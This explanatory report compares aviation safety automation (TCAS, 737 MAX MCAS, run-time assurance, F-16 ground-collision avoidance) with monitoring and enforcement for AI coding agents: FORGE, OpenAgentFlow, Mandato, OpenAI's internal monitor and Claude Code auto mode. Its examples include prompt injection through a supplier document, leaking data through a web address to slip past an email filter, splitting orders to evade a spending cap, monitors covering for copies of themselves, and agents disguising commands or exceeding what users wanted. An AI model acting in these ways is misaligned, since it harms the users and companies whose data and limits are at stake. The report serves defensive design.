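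In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after the advisory. ICAO's procedures for pilots now require this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance. This rule for controllers already existed in 2002.

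Under the FAA's guidance, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't comply also "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". The Tupolev's manual gave ground warnings precedence over TCAS, so a crew should not descend into a mountain to avoid another aircraft.

A coding agent could receive conflicting commands in the same way. Suppose it has damaged a database, and the on-call reviewer orders it to undo its changes while an automatic safeguard restores yesterday's backup. Either step alone would repair the database, but doing both at once could leave it worse than before. The company has to decide in advance which command takes precedence, and the reviewer and the safeguard each need to receive the other's order.

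### How one sensor moved the tail of the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) activates without a pilot's command. Boeing added it because the 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and are mounted higher and further forward. When the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack, these engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS corrects this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to go down. It operates only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

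The FAA (2020) reviewed the original MCAS design, the two fatal accidents and Boeing's changes. A vane on each side of the aircraft measures the angle of attack, but MCAS originally used only one vane at a time. If that vane's reading exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. But releasing a trim switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor still gave a high value, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. For example, if a pilot undid 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabilizer would end each cycle one degree further nose-down, for a total of four degrees after four cycles. Eventually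 the pilot could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the smaller surface that the control column moves.

The design also checked a reading's electrical circuit but not whether its value was correct. A unit upstream of the flight control computer labelled each angle-of-attack value "valid" unless it found a fault such as a broken wire. A bent or miscalibrated vane has no such fault, so its wrong values were also labelled "valid". The FAA calls these values "valid erroneous" data. The heartbeat from the coding agent's monitor has the same limit, since it shows that the monitor is running but not that its scores are right.

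The cockpit software included an "AOA DISAGREE" message to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack vanes gave different values. Boeing intended it for every 737 MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. On the other aircraft, a disagreement neither alerted the pilots nor restricted MCAS.

### What investigators found

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Technicians had fitted a replacement vane that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that these included reliance on a single sensor. The head of the investigating committee also criticised how MCAS was certified and the fact that the flight manual and pilot training did not cover it, according to HeraldNet's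 *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and Boeing had not tested for repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were wrong, and that the repeated activations made the failure more serious than its safety classification allowed for.

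The previous crew to fly the same aircraft had met the same fault, turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with cutout switches, and landed safely. The FAA took this as evidence that an average crew could diagnose and correct the failure with existing procedures. Its emergency directive of 7 November 2018 therefore relied on pilots to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved unexpectedly. One crew's success was thin evidence of this, because it showed only that recovery was possible, not that an average crew would manage it.

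On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' final report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by wrong angle-of-attack values. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), disputed other parts of the report. It attributed the bad readings to an object, probably a bird, that had knocked off the angle-of-attack vane. It also pointed out that Boeing had given airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. The French investigation bureau, BEA (2023), agreed with the conclusions about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance.

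These disagreements affect how much responsibility each party bears, but not the case for changing the design. A single wrong value should not have been able to move the stabilizer repeatedly, whether a bird or a wiring fault produced it. After the second crash, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure in response to any foreseeable stabilizer failure.

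### What Boeing changed

The redesign limits MCAS at several points between the reading and the movement of the tail.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack reading | One vane | Compares both vanes and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Activation | Could repeat while the reading stayed high | Once per high-angle event |
| Total movement | No limit relative to the starting position | Shuts off while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone |
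| Wrong command from one flight computer | Safe flight could depend on the pilot's response | The other computer can detect and block it |

Boeing set the limit at 5.5 degrees to allow for the small differences that are normal between the vanes, partly because air flows differently past each side of the aircraft. When the vanes agree within the limit, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and the previous result. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the vanes now read 3.2 and 7, the software uses 3.2. This prevents the result from following a single vane that swings up and down.

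When the two sensors disagree, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on for the crew, because two sensors, unlike the reactor's four, usually can't show which one is wrong. This default is safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, and MCAS matters mainly in tight turns and near a stall. The default prevents the automatic action, whereas the reactor's default triggers it.

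If the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one vane's circuit, the redesigned MCAS continues to operate using the other vane alone. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a false reading could then cause only one movement of up to 2.5 degrees. This limit protects the aircraft even if the judgement about the sensors is wrong. A cap on what one reading can trigger would be useful for the same reason in an AI system that can stop or change other programs.

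In the new check between the flight computers, each computer calculates its own stabilizer command and compares it with the other's output. If the commands differ for a cumulative second, the checking computer takes over and has the other's commands blocked. This catches a faulty chip, but the standby computer uses the same input data as the one in control. If the data are wrong, both can calculate the same wrong command. Catching a mistake in the controller's design requires a backup that works differently.

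### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed such an arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. A complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify normally runs the system, with a simple controller as backup. The backup performs less well, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly. Decision logic monitors the system and switches to the backup before the complex controller can put it in a state from which the backup could not recover.

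The standards body ASTM International applied this idea to drones in its standard F3269 in 2017, and extended it to aircraft more generally in 2021. The approach is called run-time assurance because much of the evidence for safety comes from checks made while the system runs. The complex function could be a neural network that chooses a drone's route. A safety monitor checks whether the drone is approaching a limit, a switch selects which commands reach the motors, and a recovery function brings the drone back to safety or lands it. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function most strictly, because a fault in any of them can defeat the protection.

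The monitor has to switch control to the recovery function while recovery is still possible. Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of its permitted area at 20 metres per second, and its recovery function can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Braking takes 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres. But the monitor checks only every half second, the switch takes another 0.3 seconds, and the position reading may be off by 5 metres. The complex function can therefore stay in control for another 0.8 seconds, and in the worst case it accelerates towards the edge during that time at, say, 2 metres per second squared.

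| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before the switch takes effect | 20 × 0.8 + ½ × 2 × 0.8² | 16.6 |
| Braking from the new speed of 21.6 m/s | 21.6² ÷ (2 × 4) | 58.3 |
| Position error | | 5.0 |
| **Total** | | **about 80** |

A monitor that allowed only for the 50 metres of braking could let the drone cross the edge by 30 metres, even if every component worked as designed. The distance needed also depends on speed. Under the same assumptions, a drone travelling at 5 metres per second needs 15 metres, and one travelling at 40 metres per second needs 254. A single line 254 metres from the edge would protect drones at all these speeds, but it would stop slow ones long before they were in danger. Designers therefore define the boundary by both position and speed.

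In any system of this kind, engineers first identify the states from which the recovery function can keep the system safe. The monitor then has to switch to that function early enough that nothing the complex function might do during the delay could take the system outside those states. As with the reactor's completion rule, control should not return to the complex function as soon as the reading improves. Engineers can require a larger margin or a deliberate decision by a person before it returns.

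### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works on the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The US Air Force, NASA and the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed it, and the Air Force put it into service in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the pilot has almost no room left to recover, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and then returns control.

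A warning wouldn't help much in some of these accidents, because hard turns can make fighter pilots faint. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student lost consciousness and his aircraft dived towards the ground. An instructor in another aircraft shouted at him over the radio to recover, but the automatic system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

The developers gave the system three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that repeatedly took control when they were safe. Acting late reduces these false interventions but leaves less margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

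By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. The count is persuasive for pilots who were unconscious, because they could not have recovered in time unaided, but less certain for those who were awake, because some might have pulled up a moment later. It also leaves out any harm from false activations, which a complete assessment would weigh against the lives saved.

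### Using the pattern with machine learning

Regulators are interested in run-time assurance because their usual methods don't fit machine learning well. Engineers normally trace each piece of flight software to a written requirement, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training data, and most of that behaviour has no written requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning includes monitoring a model's output in real time and falling back on a conventional system among the ways to reduce the remaining risk. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, also from 2024, distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. A boundary based on the aircraft's physical limits could in principle cover both, because it doesn't depend on how the model reaches its decisions.

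This advantage is greatest when a model steers the aircraft, since a monitor can measure speed and position without analyzing the model. It is smaller when the model interprets data, for example to find the runway in a camera image. The monitor then needs another source for the runway's location, such as satellite navigation. If that source were accurate and available everywhere, the aircraft would have little need for the model.

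A drone 80 metres from a fence still has room to stop, but many of a coding agent's actions leave no such room. An agent can send a customer database to an outside address in a single tool call, and no recovery function can bring the data back. For actions like this, the system has to enforce the boundary before the call runs.

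## How do AI agent systems separate judging an action from blocking it?

In a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every request a program makes to use a file or device and then allows or refuses it. Unlike the monitors described so far, a reference monitor also enforces its decisions. Programs must be unable to bypass or alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

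Many later systems divide this job in two. An enforcement point intercepts a request and holds it. A decision point compares a description of the request with the rules and returns an answer, such as "permit" or "deny", which the enforcement point carries out. A company can then apply one set of rules at many enforcement points, and change the rules without rewriting the software at each one. But the division adds another hand-over, and the decision point can judge the request only by what the description contains.

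For the coding agent, the natural enforcement point is the software that runs the model's tool calls.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that can only observe a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule such that, if a program breaks it, the violation happens at a definite step and nothing the program does afterward can repair it.

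A monitor can enforce the rule "After reading the customer database, the agent must not send anything to an outside address" by recording whether the agent has read the database and, if it has, halting the agent before its first outside message. The monitor can't enforce "The agent must eventually delete its temporary copy of the database" by halting the agent. The agent could always delete the copy later, so no step breaks the rule, and halting the agent would prevent it from deleting the copy.

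Adding a ten-minute deadline turns the second rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline can pass while the agent is halted. The system itself would need to be able to delete the copy, much as run-time assurance in aviation relies on a recovery function that can fly the aircraft.

The rules a system can enforce also depend on its record of the agent's earlier actions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but sending an email after reading a database may be a leak. Ordinary access control permits or forbids each kind of action regardless of earlier actions, and a content filter checks only the email. They propose judging each action by the agent's identity, its previous actions, the proposed action itself and the state of the organisation.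 Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

### One tool call through FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system with separate observation and enforcement paths. The observation path records what happens, and the enforcement path holds each action until the rules have been applied.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file, and writes a tool call to email the outside address.

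By then the observation path has recorded every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The graph marks the supplier's document as untrusted and the file as sensitive. The enforcement path suspends the email call and takes five steps:

1. It finds the message in which the agent requested the call.
2. It waits until the decision engine's copy of the graph includes everything that led to that message.
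3. It gathers facts about the call, the verified identity behind it and its history.
4. It applies the company's rules, written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones.
5. It blocks the call if any rule denies it, runs it if a rule allows it and none denies it, and otherwise follows a default that the company has chosen.

Here one rule forbids sending a message outside if both untrusted and sensitive material may have influenced it. The "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels both pass along the arrows to the email, so FORGE blocks the call and tells the agent why. The agent can then try something else.

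The second step protects the hand-over between the two paths, because without the wait the engine could approve the email before the record of the confidential file arrived. FORGE numbers each update to the graph, and each request for a decision includes the number of the update that the engine's copy must reach before it decides. This can still fail if a tool starts several tasks at once and those tasks send unrecorded messages.

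FORGE also has to overestimate influence, so it treats everything in a model's conversation history as a possible influence on what the model writes next. A monitor that watches a single run can't determine whether the confidential file affected the email, because it can't observe what the agent would have written without the file. FORGE therefore enforces a stricter rule than the company needs and sometimes blocks harmless messages.

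Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE will block every action the rules forbid, as long as every relevant action passes through the enforcement path and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover badly written rules, or code that opens its own network connection without using the tools and libraries FORGE intercepts.

### What FORGE gained and cost

The largest security test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from tasks such as banking and travel booking. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times with GPT-4o. In the results below, every agent also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

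| Added defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, checking the origin of each action's details | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, refusing important actions after any untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the harmful call. Excluding those, the success rate under the third defence falls to 0.2%. The remaining successes were in the agent's final written reply, which did not pass through the enforcement path. But with this defence the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than with no added defence, a serious drawback for many businesses.

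The rules themselves take little time to apply. With 32 agents running at once on a customer-service benchmark, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. On AgentDojo, the median total running time rose by about 6%, but the mean rose 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, which suggests that a minority of runs became much longer. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of FORGE's overhead to the extra model calls that follow a block.

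Blocking can also help an agent do its job. On airline customer-service tasks, where the rules encode what the airline permits, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, and the cost of model calls rose by less than 4%. In a test with a medical research system, agents made 40 unauthorised queries to a drug database over 15 runs without FORGE. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the correct answer in all 15 runs. The mean cost per run rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents because each blocked agent had to request approval and try again.

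### Where the judgement sits

FORGE judges with fixed rules applied to a recorded history. Other designs from 2026 put the judgement elsewhere.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes making each decision once, in a central "reasoning plane", and carrying it out at four others: network, identity, endpoint (the device or server) and data. This would replace an arrangement in which each of the four decides separately from partial information. For example, the network filter might check only that an address is permitted, and the database only that a query is permitted, so neither would detect that the agent was about to send the query's results to that address.

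Besides allowing or blocking an action, the central decision can pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. The system also tracks delegation, so if a person delegates to one agent and that agent delegates to another, the second agent has only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. An action proceeds only if every relevant plane confirms that it has completed its part. Tallam measured decision times of single-digit microseconds, but only in the core that makes the decisions, and leaves testing the full system with working agents to future work.

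*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single gate for many kinds of action, but judges them in stages. The gate first converts taps on a phone screen, tool calls and requests to other software into one common format. The first stage applies explicit rules, such as which agent may use which tool. The second looks for sensitive values and traces where they came from, so it can recognise a phone number from the address book in an outgoing email. If neither stage decides the case, a model assesses the action's meaning. Difficult cases go to a final review, which used a larger model in the test described below.

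Chen and colleagues tested the system on 300 cases they wrote themselves. The first two stages, which use fixed rules, judged 280 correctly on their own, and all four stages together judged 282 correctly. In 99% of cases, the first stage took under 0.1 milliseconds and the second under 0.5.

Rules written in advance cover less of AgentDojo-Traj, a public set of 1,220 cases that each contain a user's request, the history so far and one pending tool call. The gate sent 41% of the cases to the final model. The table compares the staged system with the final model judging every case by itself, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

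| | Unsafe calls caught (of 352) | Safe calls wrongly stopped (of 868) |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges every call | 347 | 99 |
| Staged checks, then model | 340 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues fairly credit the staged design with higher accuracy, 97.6% against 91.5%, but the model alone caught seven more unsafe calls. A company that considers one leak far worse than 82 needless interruptions could reasonably prefer the model alone. The gate also performed worse on live Android software, where it blocked 82.5% of attacks in a suite with 98 usable runs.

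*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) keeps models out of the decision to allow or refuse an agent's tool call. A person or organisation signs a mandate that lists the tools the agent may use, the permitted values for each input, and limits such as a total spend. An enforcement point between the agent and its tools holds each call while a decision point checks it against the mandate. A matching call runs at once or waits for a person's confirmation, depending on the mandate. The enforcement point refuses all other calls, including those under a mandate that has expired or whose signature can't be verified. The tool servers accept connections only from the enforcement point, so the agent can't bypass it.

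Racioppi reports no results but sets targets in advance, which makes a later failure easy to recognise. For example, the system should add no more than 5% of a tool's median running time to at least 95% of automatically approved calls, and it should log every call even when parts of it crash.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) presents a fifth design, intended as a reference to guide further research. A central service writes the policy but takes no part in individual decisions. Each agent has its own "sidecar", a separate program that intercepts the agent's requests and judges them with fixed rules or, where the context matters, with a model.

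| Design | What judges an action | Where enforcement happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Fixed rules applied to recorded history | Tool calls and web requests | Several benchmarks |
| Five-plane | One central reasoning plane | Network, identity, endpoint and data | Speed and correctness of the decision core only |
| OpenAgentFlow | Fixed rules, then models | One gate for all kinds of action | Benchmarks and an Android test |
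| Mandato | Fixed checks against a signed mandate | A gate in front of the tools | None yet |
| Sidecars | Fixed rules or a model, beside each agent | The same sidecar | Reference design |

### Delay and the central point of failure

In these measurements, applying fixed rules took less than a millisecond, so separating the decision from the block adds little delay by itself. Longer delays come from judging the call, which may take a language model seconds or a person minutes, and from a blocked agent having to find another way to finish its task.

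Dependence on a shared decision point is harder to avoid. If the decision point stops responding, the enforcement points must either refuse every action or let every action through. Tallam and Racioppi choose refusal, which is also the reactor's fail-safe default. This default stops work unnecessarily more often when more components have to confirm an action. If each of Tallam's four enforcement planes were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, about 4 actions in 1,000 would stop because at least one plane was unavailable.

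Sidecars reduce this dependence, since each could keep deciding with its last copy of the policy while the central service is down. But that copy may be out of date. If a company withdrew an agent's permission during the outage, the sidecar would keep granting it. Mandato addresses this problem by refusing all calls once its list of withdrawn mandates is older than a set limit. Shortening the limit reduces how long an agent can use a withdrawn permission, but causes more unnecessary stops.

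A central decision point also makes a mistake more harmful, because one wrong rule applies to every agent at once. Anyone who gains control of the rules controls every enforcement point that relies on them.

### Judgement without context

A gate outside the agent may also lack facts it needs. Chen and colleagues exclude cases that depend on a user's unrecorded intentions, because their gate cannot reliably determine them. But the agent may lack important facts too, and a separate decision point can sometimes supply them.

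*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look normal and that the user requested, but that break a company rule because of a fact the agent can't see. In one example, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources may read. Nothing in the file's name or the folder reveals this.

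Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases with a hidden violation and 60 similar but harmless ones, covering eight kinds of problem, such as writing to a lawyer whose contract has ended. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked through all 120 cases, and people reviewed the 600 resulting records. The models committed the violation in 286 of the 300 runs that contained one, or 95%. Their instructions told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong acknowledge probably raised the rate.

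Adding the company's general rules to the instructions reduced violations to 122 in 300 cases, ranging from 15 in 60 for one model to 51 in 60 for another. An agent given a rule that pay data is confidential still has to guess which file contains it.

Wu and Gong then ran two checkers on the records of the original runs. One searched only the visible content for words such as "salary" and for sums of money. The other, Sentinel, applied each proposed action to a temporary copy of the company's records of people, documents and permissions, then checked whether the result would break any of seven rules.

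| | Visible content only | Sentinel, with company records |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 40% | 88% |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 96% | 98% |
| Overall accuracy | 69% | 93% |

The content checker was a deliberately simple set of patterns, so its 40% result does not show what commercial products can do. But even a checker that understood the pay guidance perfectly could not tell from it that the recipient's contract had ended. Sentinel missed 37 violations. In 10 of them it asked for clarification, which counted as letting the action through, although a person answering the question might have stopped some of those actions.

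Sentinel's result depends on complete records. In a separate test, Sentinel started with a catch rate of 100%, and Wu and Gong then removed people and documents from the records at random. Sentinel caught 87% of violations on average when 90% of these entries remained, and 52% when half remained. Removing only the labels that show how widely each person or document may share information reduced the rate to 40%.

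These figures show that the right facts can make such violations detectable, but they are a favourable estimate of how well this would work in a real company. Wu and Gong wrote both the cases and the checker, and the checker has a matching rule for each of the eight kinds of problem. All the cases concern office email and file sharing. Wu and Gong also scored finished records, so the test doesn't show what an agent would have tried next after a block.

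The main lesson for the hand-over is that the request sent to the decision point should identify the specific people and documents involved. The benchmark's fictional company employs three people named David, so "Share three files with David" is too vague.

### Can filters on behaviour govern actions?

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that filters which judge behaviour can't govern an agent's actions, even in principle. McCann relies on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs comply with company policy and others don't, so every filter that tries to judge compliance will sometimes be wrong.

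McCann's alternative is to remove an agent's ability to act directly. The agent's code can only issue directives, which are structured requests for an action, and a single gate checks whether each has the required permission. The gate only has to examine a finite piece of data, not predict a program's behaviour, so it can always reach an answer.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the one McCann draws. It concerns everything a program might ever do, whereas a filter can examine one finished tool call before it runs. McCann concedes that the theorem does not apply to content filters, because they check outputs one at a time, and objects instead that no finite set of rules captures what is harmful or private in ordinary language. This objection is plausible, but it also applies to the gate. The gate can establish that an agent has permission to send email, but whether a particular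 email reveals a trade secret still depends on what the email means.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that refuses every action it can't prove harmless. Such a checker will never let a harmful action through, but it will also refuse many harmless ones. FORGE makes a similar tradeoff when it overestimates influence.

McCann also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of 100 actions falls outside its coverage is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This assumes that each action independently has a 1% chance of using an uncovered route. The chance is zero if the agent never uses such a route, but an attacker who knows of one could steer the agent to it on the first attempt. An unchecked action may also be harmless.

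McCann still has a good argument about where to put the check. In McCann's example, a filter inspects outgoing emails, so an agent instead puts sensitive data into a web address and opens the address with a browsing tool that nobody checks. Sending every action through one gate would help here, where a better email filter would not, and the gate could still use a model to judge difficult cases, as OpenAgentFlow does. McCann accepts that the two approaches complement each other, and that a gate will enforce its policy even if the policy is bad.

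McCann says the full separation requires rebuilding most existing agent software. FORGE and OpenAgentFlow avoid this by intercepting the tool calls of existing agents, but they don't cover actions taken any other way. In McCann's timing test, the gate added no noticeable delay, with medians of 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it. The test used only 50 repetitions on one kind of computer, so it shows that the check can be fast but is little evidence of how it would perform in a busy company system.

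### Which rules suit run-time enforcement

A company still has to decide which of its rules to put into such a gate. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes six criteria. A rule suits run-time enforcement if:

- the harm has to be prevented, because finding it afterwards would be too late;
- software can observe the necessary facts before the action;
- the rule is precise;
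- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
- the system can clearly record what it decided and why.

Koch applies these to an agent that buys supplies for a company.

| Requirement | Suitability | Where to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders go only to approved vendors | High | Check the vendor before each order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval | High | Hold the order until someone approves it |
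| The agent uses only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limit its credentials in advance, then check specific tools |
| Supplier rankings are fair and open to challenge | Low | Design, audits and human review |
| People can trace and replay every change | Medium to high | Record during the run, review afterwards |

This is a position paper, and nobody has yet shown that companies that use the criteria choose better controls. Koch also gives no weights for cases where the criteria conflict, for example when a harm is irreversible but the rule against it is vague. In those cases, Koch defaults to escalating to a person, which works only if someone who understands the case is available.

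Even the highest-scoring rules need careful wording. An agent could get around the €5,000 limit by placing two orders of €3,000, each of which passes the check. To prevent this, the gate has to keep a running total, as Mandato's spending limits would. The rule then applies to the agent's past orders as well as the current one, so it has to define which orders count together and over what period.

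Software's ability to observe the necessary facts depends on the system as well as the rule. The rule "Only human resources staff and managers may receive pay guidance" is precise, and a breach is hard to undo. But in Wu and Gong's example, a gate could enforce it only if someone had labelled the "Team Reference Sheet" correctly and the label reached the decision point before the agent shared the folder.

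## How do AI companies carry a monitor's finding to someone who can act?

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents and use them for their own work. Some of their checks on these agents delay an action until it has been reviewed, while others review actions already taken. Nearly all published figures on how well these checks work come from the two companies themselves.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

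In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its employees use. The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads everything an agent read and did in a session, including its tool calls and chain of thought. It grades suspicious sessions by severity, and the more serious cases go to people for review.

OpenAI reported that the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, or at most one for every 20,000 sessions. The monitor detected agents disguising commands and trying to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI said it had seen no sabotage and no scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

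The number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI checked the monitor against problems that employees had reported independently, and it had flagged all of them, plus others. This is a fairly easy test, because employees are most likely to report misbehaviour that is easy to see. The monitor covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. If 0.1% of 20 million sessions went unmonitored, that would be 20,000 sessions.

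A model that monitors another copy of itself may have the same blind spots as that copy, or cover for it. OpenAI's researchers say they reduce these risks by running several monitors, including older models, on each session.

### What the 30 minutes measure

OpenAI says that higher-severity cases go to human review within 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes don't include the time the reviewer needs to open the case, understand it and stop the agent. In the earlier coding-agent example, a 30-minute wait for the alert would have delayed the reviewer from 14:09 to 14:39.

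OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes two other 30-minute periods. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, a rule adopted after an incident in July gives staff another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore run for an hour after detection even if everyone met their targets.

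Carrying out a stop order takes much less time. By November, OpenAI had a system called Control Room that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Most of the delay allowed by OpenAI's targets is therefore for raising the alert and deciding how to respond.

### Cheap checks that call in costly ones

Having a powerful model read every message takes a lot of compute. Companies can reduce this with a classifier cascade, in which a first check that uses little compute decides which material a more demanding second check examines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first check uses 1 unit of compute per message and the second uses 100. Running the second check on 1,000 messages would use 100,000 units. If the first check reads all 1,000 and passes on 50, the total is 1,000 + 50 × 100 = 6,000 units.

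In OpenAI's August system, which runs during training and testing, activation classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the share varies widely between workloads.

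The two-stage design also lowers recall, the share of harmful cases caught, because the second check never examines a message that the first wrongly clears. The two stages' recall rates multiply, like Manheim and Homewood's coverage and detection rates, so rates of 95% and 90% give an overall recall of 85.5%. Designers therefore usually set the first check to flag too much and rely on the second to remove the false alarms.

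### From a flagged message to a banned account

Blocking a message doesn't stop its sender from rephrasing the request, so AI companies also suspend and ban accounts. Suppose someone asks a public chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily. A classifier that uses little compute detects the topic and passes the exchange to a model that uses more, which classifies the answer as one that would significantly help an attacker. Software withholds the answer within seconds and adds the finding to the user's account record. After several findings, a reviewer reads the conversations and decides whether to ban the user.

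A ban needs stronger evidence than a block because it affects everything the person might do later. If 1 harmless message in 1,000 is wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 3,000 messages has a 95% chance of at least one flag. A company that banned people after a single flag would eventually ban most of its heaviest users. Counting flags isn't enough either, since a vaccine researcher may trigger them every day. The reviewer needs the conversations and, ideally, some information about who the user is.

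When a message comes through another company's app, the AI company may know only which app sent it. It then has to ask the app's owner to find the user, or suspend the app for everyone.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Coding agents can do damage with a single command, so both companies also check some actions before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions instead of the user.

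Many actions never reach the classifier, because auto mode automatically allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, where the user can review and reverse them. The classifier judges most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and changing files elsewhere. Auto mode also suspends broad permissions the user granted earlier, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

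The classifier has two stages. The first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
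|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
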